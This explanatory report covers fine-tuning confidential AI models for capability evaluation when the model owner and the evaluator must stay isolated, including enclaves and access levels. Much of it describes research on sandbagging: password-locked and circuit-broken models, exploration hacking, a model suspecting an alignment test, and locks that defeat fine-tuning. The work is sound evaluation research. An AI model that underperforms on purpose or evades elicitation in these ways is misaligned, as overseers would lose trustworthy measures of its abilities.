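# Fine-tuning a confidential AI model to test its capabilities when owner and evaluator must stay isolated

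## What does it mean to fine-tune a model that the evaluator may not see?

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a small set of examples or rewards. Companies use it to adapt a general model to a particular job. Outside evaluators use it to test models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, because a little training can bring out abilities that questions alone miss. Getting a model to show its full ability on a task is called elicitation.

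Fine-tuning a model is difficult when its owner and evaluator must stay isolated from each other. The owner is the company or state that holds the model and wants to keep its contents secret, and the evaluator is an outside party that wants to test the model without revealing its own data and methods. Special hardware already lets them run a question-and-answer test without either seeing the other's half. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a Google model. Training is harder because it changes the model the owner is guarding.

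### How fine-tuning works

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, which specifies how to combine those numbers with an input. The input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Running a model this way, without changing its weights, is called inference.

The simplest kind of fine-tuning uses demonstrations. A demonstration is a worked example: a task x and a correct answer y. The training program looks up the probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer, given the task and the answer so far, and computes a loss:

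L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Next the program computes the gradient, a list of numbers that indicate how to change each weight to reduce the loss. It adjusts every weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch of demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked answers, so the evaluator supplies only a set of tasks and a grader. The model attempts each task, the grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt teaches the model little. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an experimental study by an AI company, estimates that the model gains roughly one bit of information per attempt, so 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The information in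 a worked answer grows with its length.

Training programs usually adjust the gradient before applying it. Adam, a common algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each step. These averages are the optimiser state. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, often with the optimiser state so that training can resume.

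Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so evaluators and companies often train an adapter instead: a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A model's weights mostly sit in rectangular tables, or matrices. For an original matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

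W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that scales the change. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. Only A and B train. That leaves r(d + k) numbers to learn in place of d × k. B starts at zero, so the product BA is zero as well and training begins from exactly the owner's model.

Hu and colleagues cut the checkpoint for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The small file can't be used by itself, though, because running the adapted model also requires W₀.

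Current evidence suggests that using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning mostly doesn't weaken the test. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of demonstrations, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. LoRA fell behind when the training data exceeded the adapter's capacity, or when the researchers attached adapters only to the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. The experiments used models much smaller than today's largest, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen.

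### Enclaves, attestation and compartments

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, uses hardware isolation to stop the machine's operator from reading its memory, which they could do on an ordinary server. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a fresh key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and the key is lost when the enclave stops. The chip also provides attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave is running. It takes a fingerprint (a hash) of each layer of software as it loads and signs the set with a private key. Before sending in any data, an outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of software it has already inspected. A cloud provider and a chip manufacturer acting together could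 defeat this protection, and attestation doesn't show whether the program it identifies is harmless.

That last gap matters when both parties bring code that they will not show each other. One answer is to divide the enclave system into compartments, isolated parts that each hold one party's code and data and exchange only agreed messages. The owner compartment holds the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator compartment holds the demonstrations, the test and the grader. Egress is the information that may leave a compartment or the enclave, and most of the design work goes into keeping it small. Trask and colleagues use a related technique, in which each side hides the sensitive lines of its code and software confirms that the hidden lines call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

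### What each side is protecting

The owner has three things to lose:

- **The weights.** A thief who copies them has the whole model without paying for its training.
- **The architecture.** Small leaks can reveal parts of it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out its internal dimensions.
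- **The training methods.** These include data recipes, settings and optimisers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published its own optimiser, MuonClip, with its Kimi K2 model; a developer that sells access to a closed model may well prefer to keep such a thing to itself.

The evaluator has four:

- **The test questions.** Once they slip into training data, later scores mean little.
- **The demonstrations.** For a dangerous task, a correct worked answer is itself dangerous. Charnock and colleagues warn that custom fine-tuning datasets could aid misuse if they leak.
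- **The graders.** An owner who knows how the marking works can train a model to please the marker.
- **The elicitation methods.** These are the prompts, tools and training settings that draw an ability out, and an owner who knows them can prepare a model to resist them.

The worry behind the last item is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe making tests robust against models trained to underperform as a very difficult open problem. Secrecy does not solve it, but it gives the owner less information about what to train the model to underperform on.

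Where the two parties share a legal system and a working relationship, lighter measures may be enough. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts, audit logs and on-site rules can probably contain the risks of deeper access. Rivals have less reason to rely on these measures. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to train their own models. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader charge against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Both accounts come from one side of a commercial and national contest, but an owner who believes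 that rivals copied models using only their ordinary answers is unlikely to offer a rival's evaluator access any closer to the weights.

Test material can also be a state secret when the evaluator is a government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests unreleased models, and its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Between states, a neutral inspector could solve this problem, but Petrie and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find one that all major powers would trust. They propose using tamper-proof hardware instead.

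### What crosses the boundary

Four flows need rules in any arrangement of this kind.

*Training data and code* start with the evaluator and must reach wherever the weights are held without the owner's staff being able to read them. The evaluator can send its own training program or use a training interface, a fixed set of commands for directing training without touching the weights. In owner-run training, the evaluator instead gives the data to the owner, who does the fine-tuning, so the evaluator gives up some of its secrecy from the start.

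*Gradients and losses* arise during training. The program computes each gradient from both the owner's secret weights and the evaluator's secret demonstrations, so the gradient can carry information about both. The evaluator usually wants to see at least the losses, because a loss that stops falling is the usual sign that a run has gone wrong.

Fine-tuning produces *updated weights*, either as an adapter or as a complete changed copy of the model. These weights must remain available until the test ends, but neither party can safely let the other take them away.

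*Test results* have to come out, because the exercise is pointless without them. The owner and evaluator can negotiate how much detail to include, since a single score reveals far less than a transcript of every answer.

### Why training is harder to isolate than inference

During inference, the program reads the weights without changing them. When the session ends and the enclave's memory is gone, only the agreed output remains. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes a design for this case but leaves training and fine-tuning out of scope.

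Training changes the model's weights, so a mistake or a malicious instruction can damage what the later test measures. The owner therefore needs a way to keep the original intact. An adapter helps because it leaves the original weights, W₀, unchanged.

Fine-tuning also produces a new model. If the evaluator has trained it towards a dangerous skill, it may be more dangerous than anything the owner had before, and it carries traces of secret demonstrations, so somebody has to destroy it. One method is key destruction, which makes encrypted data unreadable by erasing every copy of its key, but this works only if no unencrypted copy has leaked.

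The evaluator's choices also act directly on the owner's confidential model. Someone who picks the training examples and sees the gradients can probe the weights much more closely than someone who sees only the model's answers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that gradient access may help an evaluator recover internal parameters. They class fine-tuning on custom data as "grey-box" access, meaning limited access to a model's internals, and fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's own design as "white-box", or full, access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a category that fits this problem better, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.

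### A running example

In a hypothetical case with round numbers, an owner has a model with 1 trillion parameters. An evaluator wants to train it on 500 secret demonstrations and then test it on 500 secret questions. The adapter has rank 16 and covers 400 matrices, each 8,192 by 8,192. Each matrix needs 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 adapter parameters, for a total of about 105 million.

| Item | How it adds up | Size |
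|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 trillion parameters at 1 byte | 1 TB |
| Adapter | 105 million parameters at 2 bytes | 210 MB |
| Optimiser state for the adapter | 2 averages per parameter at 4 bytes | 840 MB |
| Demonstrations | 500 of 2,000 tokens, about 4 bytes per token | 4 MB |
| Test result | one score from 0 to 500 | 9 bits |

The size of the model is realistic. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists its successor at 2.8 trillion parameters of about half a byte each, or roughly 1.4 terabytes in total.

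The adapter is more of a simplification, because the 400 matrices it adapts hold only about 27 billion of the model's trillion parameters. Both Kimi models are mixtures of experts, which contain many parallel blocks of weights and use a few of them for each token. Thinking Machines got better results by adapting those blocks too, so a serious attempt at elicitation might need a larger adapter.

The adapter's relative size matters for secrecy because the adapter is large enough to hold much of the demonstrations' text. It is nearly 5,000 times smaller than the original weights but about 50 times larger than the demonstrations.

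## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting misses?

Prompting is the easier way to test a model, because the evaluator only has to send questions and read answers, and the owner's weights stay unchanged. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common kinds of elicitation: prompting a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself. Fine-tuning is worth the extra effort only if it finds abilities that prompting misses. To check whether it does, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

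### Recovering abilities that researchers hid on purpose

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes password-locked models, which perform well when a particular password appears in the prompt and poorly otherwise. To build one, the researchers trained a capable model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is what an ordinary test would find. The researchers then tried to close the gap without using the password.

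The researchers worked mainly with models of about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, and training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on 4. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because a long worked answer carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

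Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others. In some experiments, it unlocked abilities that the researchers had locked with different passwords. Fine-tuning worked much less well when the demonstrations came from a subject that had not been locked.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked model became better than Llama-7B but often scored far below what it achieved with the password, however many answers it trained on. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit weapons-related and cyber abilities.

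A lock that researchers add with a little training might also be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models that apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to undo it as models that acquired it later, but the total was still small.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation methods more widely in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which are trained further to push their internal representations away from their original values whenever the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King summarise the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on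 code generation. Activation steering, which nudges the model's internal state while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

### A blind test with and without training

In those experiments the researchers knew that the model was hiding something, which an evaluator usually doesn't know. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this harder situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, at the UK AI Security Institute with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on at least one test and three that were benign. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

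In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations, but it could not train the models. The team did not learn its results before the second phase, when it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. A classification counted as correct if the team gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50%.

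| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one of five models right without training access and two of five with it. Guessing would have done slightly better on average.

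Prompting caused much of the team's error in the first phase. Some benign models improved more than Cedar when the team changed the prompt, even when the new prompt had nothing to do with the task. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations, pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. The team concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

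The team changed its mind about Cedar after fine-tuning it. For each test, the team picked one transcript in which a stronger model solved a problem correctly, fine-tuned Cedar on it for many passes, and kept the version that gained the most. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests. After the game, the researchers confirmed that a single correct demonstration from a task brought both sandbagging models up to their full hidden ability on that task.

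Oak escaped detection because it sandbagged only on a set of hacking exercises, and the blue team ran out of time to train it on those. Training Oak on other tasks made almost no difference to its hacking score, so the team dropped its correct suspicion. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise any scores, although it had worked in some earlier studies.

Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, so the team kept suspecting it. A small model the team knew was benign gained 10 points on a group of reasoning tasks. The biggest gains came in tic-tac-toe, where most models rose to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so one demonstration game showed a sequence of moves that would work every time.

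These false positives are a serious problem for anyone trying to detect sandbagging. They matter less to an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do, because the score after training is useful whatever caused the lower score before it. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest prioritizing robust elicitation over detection. Their evidence is limited in places, though. They tested ten models in all, counting those in a practice game, and both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same Llama model. They also warn that a model trained to underperform may be easier to fix than one that sandbags because of its own goals or reasoning.

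### When good demonstrations are scarce

An evaluator may not be able to write a correct answer to a task that is too hard for its own experts. If it can still recognise one, it can use reinforcement learning.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several versions. In one, called expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems, a grader picked the 64 best attempts, and the model trained on those before trying again. They ran 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes, provided the locked model got some answers right at the start. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and rarely produced anything worth rewarding. A model locked to produce random text never improved.

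A sandbagging model could take advantage of this by performing badly on every attempt, so that the training program has no good attempts to reinforce. This strategy is known as exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), reinforcement learning failed to restore the coding ability of a strongly locked 14-billion-parameter model, but training on filtered solutions from a trusted 4-billion-parameter model restored it fully in about 100 steps.

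That is a better result than Greenblatt and colleagues got with Llama-7B's answers. The filtering may be part of the reason, though the models and tasks also differed. An evaluator with a grader can filter a weak model's answers the same way, so it doesn't always need an expert to write answers.

Demonstrations and rewards also work together. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on middling demonstrations and then using reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) lists the same sequence as an existing elicitation method, citing 2026 work by Ryd and colleagues. The demonstrations get the model to make serious attempts, and the rewards can then improve it beyond the level of whoever wrote the demonstrations.

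### Eliciting an ability without changing the weights

Le and colleagues challenged the finding that only training is reliable. Their method, reference-grafting, works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces while it processes text. They recorded the activations for about 40 pairs of inputs, one where the model answered honestly and one where it sandbagged. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. While the model runs, the method replaces each activation h with

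h′ = h − (h·v)v + t\*v

where v has length 1 and t\* is the average honest value along v. The edit sets the activation to its honest value in that one direction and leaves the rest as it was. Earlier steering methods only added a push. Le and colleagues found that the hidden ability comes back abruptly once the value passes a threshold, so a push that stops short of it achieves almost nothing.

Applied at five layers of eleven password-locked models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden gap, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password. Two to five pairs of inputs were enough to find the direction. Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions in school science. On code generation, the method did just as well in three models that specialise in code,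 but recovered only 39% in a general one.

Others have found similar effects. Tan and colleagues edited a single layer, which worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues compared how attention heads, the small units inside a model's attention layers, behaved together under honest and sandbagging instructions (*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, 2026). When they switched off the heads that changed most, four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters recovered some of the suppressed performance, and honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

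In a confidential test, these methods have the advantage of leaving the owner's weights unchanged, so there is no new model to destroy afterwards. The evaluator may also not need dangerous demonstrations, because a direction that Le and colleagues found with school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology.

But grafting requires a program that can read and edit activations in the owner's model, and a few reference runs in which the model is known to be doing its best. The main experiments used the password to produce those runs. A real evaluator won't have a password, and one that did could unlock the model without grafting. When Le and colleagues tried to recover hidden hazardous knowledge with a reference that didn't depend on the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap, compared with about 90% on school science using a few password runs. The evaluator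 also can't borrow a reference from an easier case, since a direction taken from a model instructed to answer badly recovered almost nothing from a model with a trained-in lock.

There is therefore still a stronger case for fine-tuning when the evaluator doesn't trust the model. The good demonstrations come from outside the model, so the evaluator doesn't first have to find examples of it behaving honestly. Where an honest reference exists, grafting is a useful second check that takes few resources.

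Grafting and fine-tuning can both fail on the same model. On the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, grafting slightly lowered the score and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, even though the model still performed well with the password. Tan and colleagues restored the ability in their own circuit-broken models, but they did so by replaying the internal state that a password leaves behind. An owner who wanted to hide an ability could use this kind of lock, and the evaluator's fine-tuning results would then look just like those from a model without the ability.

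### Does training reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning can also lead an evaluator to overestimate how much ability a model was hiding. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, although Oak had been hiding only 13, so some of the gain must have had another source. An owner faced with a bad result could reasonably say that the evaluator had taught the model the skill and then reported it.

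The distinction also matters for risk, because people with few resources may be able to draw out an ability the model already has, while teaching it a new one takes more information (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*).

Researchers disagree about how often fine-tuning teaches a model new abilities. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that it rarely changes the underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few more training steps bring back the abilities underneath. Many later studies similarly concluded that reinforcement learning makes answers the model could already find more likely but adds no new ones. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) disputes this. After training with a weaker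 model's wrong drafts in the prompt, the model solved more problems from recent mathematics contests than the untrained model did, even when both had many attempts at each one. Yet the paper also describes this as bringing out dormant abilities, so part of the disagreement is over what it means to have an ability.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a language model's accessible support as the set of answers it can produce within a practical budget of attempts and computing. The budget matters because a model gives every possible answer some probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce any of them. Under their definition, training elicits an ability if it makes answers already in the set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set.

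Their analysis explains how reinforcement learning can raise a score enormously without creating anything. Many training programs reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. For two answers a and b, the best trade-off satisfies

log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

where p is the probability before training, q is the probability after it, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a wrong answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as the right one, the right one earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. After training, the right answer is about 22 times as likely as the wrong one. The model looks transformed, but the right answer was within reach all along.

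This suggests a simple control, sampling many answers before training. If the model gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including a success. A success is good evidence that the ability was already there, but finding none proves little when the model may be sandbagging, because a lock can push the right answer's probability far below one in 1,000.

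Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much the model learns. Their measure, excess description length, is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on demonstration i just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of demonstrations, and L is the average loss on new examples after training. Suppose training on 500 demonstrations lowers the loss per example from 20 bits to 5. If the loss drops suddenly after 4 demonstrations, the EDL is 4 × 15 = 60 bits. If it falls steadily over all 500, the EDL is 500 × 7.5 = 3,750 bits. A sudden drop suggests that the model already had the ability, and a steady decline suggests that it was learning something new. If the answers are random, memorising them doesn't help with new examples, so the EDL stays near zero.

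*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. Counting demonstrations is a poor substitute for this measure because some demonstrations hold very little information. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, needed hundreds of multiple-choice answers to restore an ability that they knew was present. A model also often learns the format of an answer first, which can look like a sudden gain in ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part that contains the answer.

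An evaluator can also limit how much the model can learn by training only a small number of parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 2 bytes each, 10,000 parameters take up 20 kilobytes, while the 500 demonstrations in the running example take up 4 megabytes. An adapter that small can store little new material, so a large gain from it would be hard to attribute to teaching.

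The evaluator can also run two controls that don't depend on theory. The first is to train a trusted, comparable model on the same demonstrations and see how much it improves. The second is to train the target on poor answers. Greenblatt and colleagues did this using answers from the weak model that their locked models already imitated. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so some of the benefit of training evidently doesn't depend on what the demonstrations contain.

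None of these controls can show conclusively, for a single model, whether fine-tuning revealed an existing ability or taught a new one, and in some tests the evaluator may not need to know. If the evaluator is worried that a thief or a customer will fine-tune the model for harm, abilities that are easy to teach matter too, which is why OpenAI ran a malicious fine-tuning study on its own open-weight model.

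### How much data and how many runs a test needs

For tasks with long answers, a handful of correct demonstrations may be enough, and the 500 in the running example would be generous. Multiple-choice tests need a few hundred. The evaluator should have demonstrations for every task it tests, because a model like Oak can sandbag on one task and behave normally on the rest. The evaluator must also keep the test questions separate from the demonstrations and change the details of any exercise that a model could pass by copying, as happened with tic-tac-toe.

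One training run is not enough because results vary with the random starting point, which is why Greenblatt and colleagues repeated their experiments three times. Repeating five tasks three times each on both the target and a trusted comparison model takes 30 runs, and trying different learning rates or numbers of passes over the training data adds more. The evaluator also needs a separate set of questions for choosing between those settings. The blue team kept whichever version scored best on the test itself, which tends to make the gain look bigger than it is.

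Demonstrations won't suit every model or task. Taylor and colleagues warn that reasoning models develop their own styles of working through a problem, and that training on another model's transcripts could disrupt those styles. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write an ideal answer. A protocol therefore also has to support training with rewards, which is more demanding because the evaluator's grader and any tools the task requires must run alongside the model throughout training. With 500 tasks and 32 attempts at each, the model makes 16,000 attempts. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it has about 16 successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in 100,000, there will probably be none, and the evaluator will need to provide some demonstrations to get it started.

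## Have outside evaluators been able to fine-tune confidential models?

Outsiders can already fine-tune some closed models through paid services. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The customer uploads training examples and uses the changed model online without receiving its weights. This keeps the owner's weights secret but not the customer's examples, which end up on the provider's computers.

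An evaluator whose demonstrations are dangerous or classified needs protection too. One of the two main attempts to give evaluators deeper access to confidential models uses enclaves to keep each side's material from the other. The enclave trials in 2024 and 2026 ran models without training them. The other attempt brings evaluators into the company's offices, and the companies' public descriptions of these arrangements don't mention fine-tuning.

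### What kind of access fine-tuning is

Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, one level above black-box access, where the evaluator only sends prompts and reads answers. They think the main benefit of fine-tuning is a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. They consider it especially valuable for models that others will later be able to modify, either because the weights are public or because the owner sells fine-tuning.

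They call this access "unfiltered" fine-tuning, meaning that the owner doesn't reject harmful training examples. Rejecting them would rule out most tests of harmful abilities.

They see the main risk as what the evaluator learns. Someone who has trained a model to do harm knows which examples work and how to get past the safeguards, and could leak or misuse that knowledge. The owner may also worry about its reputation if the test reveals something alarming.

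Fine-tuning with a custom loss function counts as white-box access. A custom loss can reward something other than the demonstrated answers, such as a particular pattern in the model's activations, so the evaluator can look for hidden behaviour that no demonstration describes. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to produce the most accurate tests. They also consider it the most dangerous for the owner, because the evaluator can see all activations and gradients.

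European rules give evaluators some support. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, appropriate can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They suggest the following interpretation:

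| Standard in the Code | Access to the model | When it might be suitable | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box | Minor updates and low-risk models | None |
| State of the art | Grey-box | Models with a significant jump in ability | On the evaluator's own data |
| More innovative | White-box | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test result | Also with a custom loss |

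If regulators adopted this reading, an evaluator could expect to fine-tune any model much more capable than the last one. But so far it is only a proposal by researchers, who add that the standards may change.

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week would be very little time for the 30 or so training runs in a careful fine-tuning test, especially as the evaluator also needs time to prepare demonstrations and fix mistakes.

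### What evaluators do when they cannot train

Evaluators can get extensive access to a company's best models without being able to train them. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. This is still black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definitions, because METR read what the models wrote but did not examine or change their internals.

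OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives advice on getting the most out of this kind of access. It concentrates on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. The effects can be large. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score that is still rising with budget as a lower bound.

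The playbook doesn't mention fine-tuning. To test a model's strongest performance, it recommends the harness, tools and budget that "a capable user would reasonably use". This standard is sensible for a model that people can use only through the company's service, but less suitable for estimating what a thief could do with stolen weights, because a thief can train the model.

Better harnesses also can't settle whether a model is sandbagging. The playbook describes a test in which Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove the ability or block the release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. A model that suspects such a test may have a reason to behave well during it, so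 the correct answers are weaker evidence against sandbagging. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations would provide separate evidence about whether the model was sandbagging.

### The first enclave trial, in 2024

A small trial in 2024 tested whether two organisations could run an evaluation in an enclave without showing each other their material. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran it with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

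The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's private tests, so neither side risked real secrets. The model ran in Microsoft's cloud on an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) with enclave features. The researchers tested only inference and did not try to hide the model's architecture.

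With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest of the time checking and approving things, even though the model was tiny and nothing was secret.

### The double-blind test of Gemini, in 2026

The next test used a model and prompts that were actually secret. Google DeepMind supplied a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was the evaluator, and OpenMined provided its PySyft software to run the exchange.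 Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The model ran on a single machine in Google's cloud, with one H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. The GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the terabyte of weights in the running example would need at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues say the next step is to use clusters of machines.

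They describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The owner prepares its weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares its test and analysis code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each party can upload a fake version of its model or test for the other to practise on. When the model uses a standard interface, they can skip this step.
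5. Each party uploads its real code and secret files, with the sensitive parts of the code hidden if necessary.
6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it. The enclave won't run anything that only one of them has approved.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.

The enclave then shuts down. The intended division of knowledge in the AILuminate test was as follows:

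| Item | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Inference code | Yes | Only part of it |
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| The model's answers | No | Yes |

In this test the answers themselves left the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them outside it. That suits an evaluator who needs human judgement, but it gives the evaluator far more information about the model than a single score would. Trask and colleagues don't publish any scores, but they show that two organisations will put real confidential material through the process.

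Google DeepMind's announcement of the project, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper describes several gaps, so it supports a more qualified claim.

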